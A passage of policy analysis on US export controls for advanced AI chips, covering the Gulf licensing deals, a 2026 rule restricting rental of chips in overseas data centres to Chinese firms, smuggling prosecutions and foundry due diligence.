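Two days after BIS dropped the rule, President Trump unveiled an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the first gigawatt the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, would lead the work with American partners. Reuters reported that, under preliminary terms, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

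Saudi Arabia made its own agreement on the same trip. Its state-owned AI company, Humain, said it would start with 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and buy several hundred thousand over five years.

The announcements did not grant licences, and neither company received one for six months. During that time, American officials pressed the UAE to firm up its promised investments in the United States. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that BIS had approved several billion dollars of Nvidia sales to the UAE, but none to G42.

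On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. Even if each chip had only the B200's TPP of 36,000, each company's allowance would total 1.26 billion. That is 60 per cent more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed all the ordinary licensed buyers in either country combined over three years. The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but did not publish them.

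### The UAE campus, from request to shipment

At first, a supplier that wanted to send chips to G42 had to apply to BIS like any other exporter to the Gulf, and the application went through the normal departmental review while the US and UAE governments bargained over investment and security. G42 also had to overcome American suspicion of its past dealings with Huawei and other Chinese companies. In 2024, during the Biden administration, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in a deal that included security assurances to both governments, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment.

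In July 2026 BIS replaced most of this process with a list of approved buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) exempts UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) from needing licences for advanced chips. Other buyers in the UAE still need them.

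BIS described the UAE as a close military partner that had helped the United States in its war with Iran that year. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the UAE's new access to chips as a reward for that help.

A supplier must now check that the company receiving the chips and all the end users are on the list. It must also check that the sale doesn't break the separate rules on forbidden users and uses. If the sale passes both checks, the supplier can ship the chips without asking BIS.

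BIS extended its approval of the American companies to all their subsidiaries, but it did not say the same about G42. Khazna, the G42 company building the campus, is not named on the list, so a supplier would be wise to ask BIS before making Khazna the recipient. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that G42 and Core42 can receive chips without a licence but cannot use a broader exception that covers sensitive equipment such as thermal cameras. G42 may therefore need a licence for the cameras that guard its data centre but not for the chips inside.

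The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. By then, both must "become U.S. companies" or apply again, but the rule does not define that phrase. A new legal headquarters would bring G42 more firmly under American law, but it would not change who works in the buildings or rents the chips.

Iran named the campus as a military target during the war. In September 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the UAE would replace the single ten-square-mile site with smaller, hardened sites. American planning had concentrated on the theft and diversion of advanced chips rather than the risk of a missile hitting a large stock of them.

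Construction of the first part continued anyway. On 8 December, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj 2026) reported that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the facility was entering commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and other systems. If each Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the supporting equipment, the two buildings could run up to 100,000 chips. The announcement did not give the number of chips delivered. Nineteen months after the two presidents unveiled the project, the buildings for 4 per cent of the planned capacity were finished, and there was no public evidence that they were full of chips.

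### What Gulf buyers had received by December 2026

| Buyer | Announced | Approved | In place |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and partners, UAE campus | 5 gigawatts | Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 in 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 | Buildings for 200 megawatts; number of chips not public |
| Microsoft, UAE | Several data centres | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s under Biden and 60,400 more in September 2025 | At least the first 21,500 |
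| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Several hundred thousand Nvidia chips | Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips in 2025 | Number of chips not public |

The figures Microsoft published in November 2025 are the clearest evidence that chips have arrived. They are also modest, since an A100 has less than a third of an H100's total processing performance.

In September 2026 Humain and the developer DataVolt began building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). A month later Humain agreed with Nvidia on another 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Those 84 megawatts could run around 40,000 Blackwell chips, more than the 2025 approval covers. Saudi Arabia has not received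 the UAE's special treatment, so Humain probably needs further licences.

Smaller buyers have made progress too. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) describes an expansion by Aleria, which is not on the UAE list. Its suppliers would therefore have needed a licence for any controlled chips installed in the expansion.

### Complete packages and coalitions

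The second Trump administration also wants to sell more than chips. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting American hardware, models, software and standards to countries willing to join an American-led alliance. The administration reasoned that these countries would otherwise build on Chinese technology. The day the plan was released, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, directing the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program.

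The programme supports "full-stack" packages. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* lists their contents as hardware, AI models and security software, data systems, and services such as cloud computing. A health ministry could buy a working system for reading scans from one consortium of companies instead of choosing a chip, a cloud provider and a model separately. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited companies to prepare standing packages that American officials could present to foreign governments.

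According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, the main benefits for members of a package that the Commerce Secretary designates are diplomatic support, faster processing of export licences and priority access to federal financing. Members still need the licences themselves. If a package includes H100s for a Saudi company, for example, BIS must still approve them, though it should process the application faster.

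The department accepted applications from April to June 2026. On 6 July the International Trade Administration (2026) said it had received 78 and that the designations were still to come. Any package designated since then has had little time to produce exports, so the programme has tested companies' interest in selling but not yet foreign governments' interest in buying.

In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition whose members sign a non-binding declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom were among the first members, and the UAE joined in January 2026. Membership may help a government in negotiations, but it does not entitle it to chips. Six months after joining, the UAE received better export terms, whereas Singapore ended up on the list of countries that need licences.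 The coalition is best understood as a forum where Washington can seek cooperation on supply chains and export controls, while BIS still decides on chip exports.

### Published standards against negotiated terms

Negotiation has been slower than it looks. G42 waited six months for its first licence after the presidential announcement, and most of the delay came from the bargaining that a deal requires. But the Biden administration's programme produced no known approvals in the seven months before the next administration changed course. Seven months was arguably a short trial for a system in which companies had to document their security and governments had to give assurances. Since July 2026 the Commerce Secretary has had 30 days to decide whether to add a buyer to the UAE list, which should be quicker than either earlier method.

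That speed comes partly from consulting fewer people. The Defense and Energy departments have no formal role, just as they have none in adding countries to the list, although both sat on the committee for validated end users.

Published standards are easier for a company planning a data centre to work with than national deals. The company can estimate the cost of compliance before it buys land, and if its application is rejected, it has some idea of what to fix. A company in Kenya or Kazakhstan has no comparable guide to what a national deal would require, or whether the US would negotiate one. But the standards lasted only months, so companies that spent money preparing for a universal authorisation got nothing for it, while G42 has its chips approved until April 2027.

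The security conditions are harder to compare because those on the G42 and Humain licences are secret. They could be stricter than the 2024 standards, and secrecy lets officials tailor terms to a particular threat without revealing gaps to an adversary. But the July 2026 rule removed the need for individual licences, and its published text does not require customer lists, half-yearly reports or inspections of G42's data centres. BIS mentions UAE commitments to protect the technology and has an export control officer in the country, but outsiders cannot tell whether these arrangements make up for the missing requirements. On the public evidence, the Biden administration's programme was clearly more demanding.

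Deals give the United States more leverage than a fixed standard does. A standard can require a company to protect its chips, but a negotiator can also ask the company's government to invest in the United States, cut ties with Huawei or help in a war. Approving chips in instalments, as the Commerce Department did in November 2025, gives the buyer a reason to keep its promises. But a rich and strategically important buyer has leverage too. By July 2026 the United States needed the UAE's help against Iran, and it gave G42 access to chips without a numerical limit. The 2027 expiry date preserves some American influence over future shipments, but chips already in Abu Dhabi will keep working after that date.

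Negotiated terms are also more exposed to favouritism, and the UAE rule contains an example. In it, BIS says it intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, but gives no reason for singling it out. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family. The currency is pegged to the dollar, and its issuer can earn interest on the money backing it. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would yield $80 million a year while the coins stayed in circulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify about the rule.

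None of this proves that the investment influenced the rule. The UAE had a strong claim to better treatment on other grounds, and the Biden administration had named it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. Standards also leave room for favouritism. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS gave general criteria for the favoured countries but did not explain how it had applied them to each one. Large American cloud companies, many of which already met FedRAMP requirements, would also have found the security rules easiest to meet. Still, to gain approval under the 2024 programme, a company would have had to answer a published list of questions for review by a committee of four departments. BIS could require the same of MGX and G42 without giving up the agreement with the UAE, and it could publish the security conditions in enough detail for Congress and rival applicants to judge them.

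## Renting US chips through data centres abroad

Until November 2026, a company in Shanghai that could not buy H100s could lawfully rent them from a data centre in Malaysia. The data centre's owner imported the chips and kept them. The Shanghai company sent its data, trained a model on the chips and downloaded the result.

According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. The EAR control goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents time on a processor receives none of these. BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners could run on an American server but not download, which has since made it harder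 to determine whether using an AI model remotely counts as an export.

The policy made sense when companies mostly used the cloud for websites and office software. But after October 2022, BIS would normally refuse to let a Chinese company buy one H100, while no general rule stopped the same company from renting 10,000. Controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence still applied. BIS could also attach conditions about Chinese customers when it licensed a data centre's chip purchases, as it did in the Gulf. It could not do this in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan, where data centres could import the chips without a licence.

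### Chinese developers in foreign data centres

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with 60 hard drives in their luggage. The drives held 4.8 petabytes of training data, which would have taken months to send over the internet. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the engineers probably had access to about 2,400.

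That November, the same newspaper reported a deal in which two companies stood between Nvidia and the final user. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur. Aivres sold 32 racks, with about 2,300 Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Indosat installed them in Jakarta for a customer it had already found, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. BIS had put Inspur on the Entity List, but the listing did not cover Aivres, and the sale appears to have been legal.

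The largest Chinese companies rented far more. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent had secured much of a cluster of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through the cloud company Aolani. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), by November the Journal was describing giant Malaysian data centres as a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. ABC News reported that Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose dealings with Nvidia became a scandal shortly before the new rule, also rented out chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers.

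These are press accounts of individual deals, some still only planned when the stories appeared, and nobody has published a reliable total. They suggest that renting mattered more than buying under licence. By November 2026, several large Chinese internet companies had each received roughly 10,000 H200s in China. The ByteDance project alone would have more than three times that number of chips, each more than twice as fast as an H200.

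### Customer checks, guidance and a bill

The Biden administration first tried to find out who the customers were. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including the account's ultimate owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could then have restricted particular customers or countries.

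The proposal relied on emergency economic powers rather than ECRA, so the 2009 opinion did not block it. But it covered only American providers and their resellers. An independent Malaysian company that bought its own Nvidia servers would not have had to check its customers' identities, and cloud companies warned that customers who disliked the paperwork would move to such competitors. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order on which the reporting of AI training was based. The order that was the basis for the identity checks, which Trump had signed in January 2021, remained in force.

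In May 2025, on the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on training models for Chinese parties. It warned that suppliers might need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they knew that the operator would use them to train models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who helped with such training could also need a licence. BIS was applying existing rules, so the guidance did not cover shopping assistants or ordinary chatbots. Its main effect was probably to make suppliers ask more questions, because a general-purpose model can have military uses the developer never mentions.

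Congress considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under ECRA. Michael Lawler, the New York Republican who introduced it, argued that controls on physical exports still let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate never took it up. The House passed the current version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

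The bill was still in the Senate when the administration acted in November. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) predicted on 12 November that the bill or something similar would move forward. Three weeks later, in *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) still listed it among upcoming legislation. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

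### How section 744.24 works

The remote access rule closes much of the gap without the bill. Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, BIS controls the delivery of chips to a data centre, and whether the supplier needs a licence depends on whom the data centre will serve. This is less direct than treating remote access itself as an export, which is how AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule.

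Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer has an order for 2,000 H100s from an operator in Japan, which would normally need no licence. The operator plans to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. As Morrison Foerster explains the rule, the manufacturer needs a licence if all of the following are true:

- the goods fall under 3A090 or 4A090, or are related items such as encryption products that contain a controlled chip (high-bandwidth memory sold separately does not count);
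- the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to or for companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in a Group D:5 country or Macau;
- the manufacturer has "knowledge" of this at the time of the sale.

The manufacturer in this example needs a licence, because 1,000 H100s come to 15.8 million TPP and the customer's ultimate parent is in China. Building the chips into its own servers makes no difference, because BIS does not apply the usual exemption for foreign products with few American parts here.

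Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A manufacturer that hears rumours of a Chinese tenant and decides not to ask therefore risks being treated as if it knew.

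The headquarters test is based on where a company is headquartered, even if it is registered elsewhere. ByteDance's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Beijing, so its subsidiaries count as Chinese wherever they are. The words "to or for" and the reference to indirect access are meant to cover a middleman who rents the chips and passes the access on. A start-up founded by Chinese engineers that has really moved to Singapore and has no Chinese parent seems to fall outside the test. A minority stake held by Chinese investors would be a reason for more checks but would not by itself make the start-up a Chinese company.

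An operator might buy chips for Japanese customers and sign up a Chinese one a year later. BIS covers this case through the concept of an in-country transfer, which under the EAR includes a change in an item's use or user, even if the item never moves. Once the operator's service to Chinese companies passes the threshold, the operator or anyone else who makes the transfer needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale.

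BIS reviews applications case by case. This is more generous than its policy on sales, since a Chinese company that wants to own H100s in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. The difference is defensible because the operator keeps the chips and can end the service, but it gives Chinese companies a reason to rent from an independent operator instead of building their own data centres.

BIS does not require a licence for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. It says these systems, used by online retailers and social media companies, do not pose the same threat to national security.

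### How much computing power the threshold allows

An operator can provide 758 H100s to Chinese customers without exceeding 12 million TPP. The limit is the same for H200s, which have almost identical TPP. For B200s it is 333, enough to fill four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The 12 million threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let one small buyer import each year.

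Every deal described above is well over it. The table assumes H100-class chips in the first row and a TPP of 36,000 per Blackwell chip in the others.

| Customer and place | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' employer, Malaysia | About 2,400 | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | About 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, Osaka | Up to 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |
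| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | About 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

A company can still do useful work below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million hours of H800 time on a cluster of 2,048 chips. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so a company with 758 of either chip could repeat the run in about five months. V3 was among the best open models at the time, but the leading developers now use far more computing power. The threshold therefore makes it very hard to train a leading model at one rented site, but it still allows a company to train smaller models, run experiments and serve a fair number of users.

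TPP also measures speed, so the limit doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented. A Chinese company that rents 1,500 H100s for a week is over the limit, but one that rents 750 for a year is under it, even though it gets 26 times as much computing.

### Splitting capacity and hiding customers

To stop operators getting round the limit per data centre by using several sites, BIS applies a single limit to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with three connected sites therefore gets one allowance, though if it separated them properly it could argue for three, totalling 2,274 H100s. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might combine them, and to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the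 rest.

The outcome is less clear when a Chinese company rents from unrelated operators. Ten of them could each provide 758 H100s, and the customer could use its own software to spread its users' requests across all ten. The sites would in practice be balancing workloads, but the operators might not know about one another, and there is no breach without knowledge. This arrangement would work well for running a finished model, since each request can go to a different site, but connections between distant sites are too slow to train a large model well.

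It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them together. BIS's explanation refers in one place to supplying "an entity" and in others to supplying "companies". An operator with ten unrelated Chinese customers, each using 500 H100s, would be under the limit if customers are counted separately and far over it if they are counted together. The phrase "aggregate TPP" favours counting them together, and a cautious operator will do so.

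Indirect customers are harder to police, and better-drafted rules would solve only part of the problem. In the INF Tech deal, Indosat knew who the tenant was, so BIS would now expect Aivres to ask. But an operator may sell capacity to a reseller in Singapore, which sells it to a software company in Hong Kong, which works for a developer in Hangzhou, and each company may know only its own customer. BIS can require the operator to investigate, and ABC News reports that data centres serving companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users. A determined buyer can still use a company with a clean ownership record as a front, and BIS would then have to prove that someone in the chain knew about the real buyer or avoided finding out.

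The exemption for recommender systems depends on what customers do with the chips, which is hard to observe from outside. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and is also one of China's leading AI developers. It could use the same H100s to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. A data centre operator can measure power use and network traffic but often cannot see which program a customer is running, and recommender systems increasingly use the same kind of neural network as language models. BIS could make the exemption much safer by requiring customers to use separate machines and keep logs that an outside auditor can inspect.

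Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Section 744.24 does not apply, because a chip that goes from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia is never exported. American authorities can at least inspect those data centres and serve court orders on their owners. But if the danger lies in the model that a Chinese company trains, it makes little difference whether the chips were in Virginia or Johor. The Remote Access Security Act would address this better, because BIS could control remote access even when no chips are shipped or transferred.

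### Services that began before the rule

Some operators were already renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies when the rule took effect on 19 November. BIS gave those that want to continue 90 days to get a licence. According to AIAIAI.FYI, this period ends on 17 February 2027, and shipments already on their way on 19 November can be completed until 21 December.

BIS's normal procedure allows up to 90 days for an application, so an operator that spends a month collecting ownership records could reach the deadline without an answer.

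The legal basis is also weaker here than for new sales. If an operator received its chips lawfully in 2025 and has served the same Chinese customer ever since, nobody is exporting anything and the use has not changed. BIS may have recognised this, since the stated consequence of missing the deadline is that the operator will "face future export restrictions". That sounds more like a threat to withhold future chips than a claim that the present service is illegal. It should work on a growing company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but will have less effect on an operator that has already bought all the chips it wants.

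BIS has also made claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". The dispute matters because the government could still bring cases over those arrangements. Operators and their suppliers can point to BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 and to the narrow scope of the May 2025 guidance. BIS notes that exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for entities" headquartered in arms-embargoed countries. Read broadly, those words could cover a data centre built to order for one Chinese tenant, even if the tenant never owned a chip. They apply much less clearly to an ordinary cloud company with some Chinese customers among many others. A court would probably want to know why BIS had let the large, widely reported deals go ahead if it thought they were illegal.

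### The argument over closing the gap

BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that companies can use large amounts of computing power to train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and those models are equally capable whether the developer owned or rented the chips.

Patel and colleagues argue for letting Chinese developers keep renting US chips. They say that American companies earn the profits, and that the United States can watch what Chinese laboratories are doing and cut them off almost instantly. They add that renting gives Chinese developers slightly less reason to switch to Chinese chips, and that these developers publish research and open models that American start-ups use. They still support some restrictions on China and say that a system like the Diffusion Rule makes the most sense.

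Patel and colleagues' point about cutting off access is the most persuasive. The United States can press an operator in Johor to cut off a customer because the operator wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but it has no such leverage over a chip in Shenzhen. It cannot, however, take back a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded. Their claim about monitoring is weaker, because before November an independent foreign operator had no general duty to tell the US government who its customers were, let alone what they were training. BIS can get that information by making reporting a condition of licences. A well-run licensing system could therefore keep much of what Patel and colleagues value about renting, but those advantages will disappear if BIS refuses nearly every application.

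It is hard to predict how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will use this discretion, partly because, according to its own announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS staff must now decide what counts as a linked data centre or a recommender system under a rule they did not write.

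Companies reacted before BIS had announced any licensing decisions. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis estimated that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That figure covers barely two weeks, and some of the disruption comes from the new licence requirements for those four countries, which affect even operators with no Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and keep running models abroad. That would fit the threshold, which is much more restrictive for one large cluster than for many small ones.

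BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster urges companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding sites together. BIS will then have 29 days to change either one before existing operators need their licences.

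## Smuggling, front companies and enforcement

Most Chinese companies that rented chips abroad before November 2026 acted legally. Others obtained chips they were barred from having, usually by getting someone to lie to a seller, a shipper or a factory. Under ECRA, a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction, even if the company broke the rules by mistake.

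### How chips have reached barred buyers

American court files describe similar methods in case after case. A company with no visible Chinese connection orders servers and says it will use them itself or pass them to a customer in a permitted country. The servers go to a warehouse, where workers repack or relabel them. The servers then go, often with false paperwork, to a country that attracts little suspicion, and another company sends them on to China.

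In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty to smuggling. He and his company, Hao Global, had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and had received more than $50 million from China. In a related case, prosecutors said that workers at American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", a company that apparently did not exist. The Justice Department announced both cases on 8 December 2025, the same day that President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

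In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with buying chips for China through Janford Realtor, a company that sold no property. According to the indictment, the defendants sent 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand, and the authorities stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

In a much larger case in New York in March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in two years, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They also allege that, after the real servers had left, the defendants put dummy ones in a warehouse for inspectors to see. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro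 itself.

Other governments have brought cases too. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers, worth about $390 million, went to Malaysia, and Singapore's law minister said the government did not know whether they had stayed there.

### Estimates of the number of smuggled chips

In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide mostly because they relied on press investigations and other public evidence, and had to guess how much of the trade had gone unnoticed.

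A month later, the Financial Times used a narrower method, drawing on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. It concluded that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened controls on the H20. It also found that a rack of eight B200s sold for about $490,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, a rate of about 65,000 a year.

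Criminal cases give a rough minimum for the number of chips smuggled. The Texas and New York cases together involve at least $670 million of goods. At $40,000 to $60,000 per chip, including a share of the server's cost, that is 11,000 to 17,000 chips.

These figures are imprecise, but they suggest that smuggling has mattered at least as much as licensed sales, which had probably delivered only tens of thousands of H200s to mainland China by November 2026.

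Nvidia long played the problem down. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. Hsu's guilty plea five months later made that position untenable. Nvidia argues more convincingly that smuggled chips are less useful, because it does not repair or support them and a large data centre needs both services. A smuggled chip is therefore probably worth less to its owner than a legal one, though Chinese buyers have still been willing to pay well above the American price.

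### Megaspeed and Huang's resignation

The investigation with the greatest political effect concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products in roughly two years. The company rented computing power in Malaysia to Chinese customers, which was generally legal at the time.

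American investigators wanted to know whether some of the chips had gone on to China. Megaspeed's ownership also mattered because, since late 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent. A hidden Chinese parent could have made the sales illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the official timeline from a statement by the Justice and Commerce departments. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. That autumn, Nvidia said publicly that it had found no reason to believe Megaspeed had diverted its chips. This is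 consistent with Nvidia's decision to stop sales, since a supplier may stop selling as a precaution.

The case became a national scandal in late October 2026, when the New York Times reported that Huang had had an extramarital affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. He resigned on 12 November, after reports of a second relationship, with an Nvidia employee. Trump had urged him two days earlier to fight for his job, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). Huang also left the board, according to Lilly's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Resigns After 33 Years, As Interim CEO Steps In* (2026), and Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over temporarily. Nvidia has opened an independent investigation into the reported foreign intelligence effort, according to Edwards's *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO after 33 years in the role* (2026). Beijing has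 rejected the spying allegations, according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*.

Little of this bears directly on whether anyone broke export law. The public record shows that the government investigated Megaspeed and that Nvidia stopped supplying it, but not that Megaspeed sent chips to China, that Nvidia knew of any diversion, or that Huang gave away secrets or changed a sale because of the relationship. The Justice Department's statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. The technology analyst Nick Patience noted on the day of the resignation that the department's investigation was still running.

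The senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry or moved it to the Justice Department. They gave him until 1 December to reply. Such a transfer could be innocent, because prosecutors normally lead criminal cases. But BIS can act against a doubtful buyer without a conviction, by putting the company on the Entity List or sending its suppliers an "is informed" letter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint that Commerce had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed suggests that BIS held back.

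The scandal quickly changed the politics of chip exports. Reuters reported that members of both parties had called for tighter limits and that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the remote access rule of 16 November the first policy response. But the administration had been drafting limits on Malaysia and Thailand since mid-2025, so the scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. On 20 November Trump promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centres in other countries, but EconoTimes reports that he gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials.

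### The foundry due diligence rule

A Chinese company can also get advanced chips by designing them itself and having them made by a foreign foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The largest foundry company is Taiwan's TSMC. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei, traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying that company. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

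The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Each provides roughly a third of an H100's speed, and some will have failed during assembly. Even so, this deception may have given China more computing power than all the Nvidia chips smuggled in 2024.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, usually called the foundry due diligence rule. Its explanation does not mention the Huawei case, but it describes the same problem. A designer could understate a chip's performance, and the foundry often couldn't check. Some contracts barred foundries from examining the design file, and even with the file it was hard to work out how fast the finished chip would be. A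 customer could also order dies that looked harmless and have another company package them together into a powerful processor.

At the same time, BIS put 16 companies, including Sophgo, on the Entity List. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) quotes BIS as saying it listed them because they had helped develop advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes.

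The rule reverses the burden of proof. BIS presumes that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The foundry, or the company that packages the chip, must treat it as controlled unless someone reliable vouches for it.

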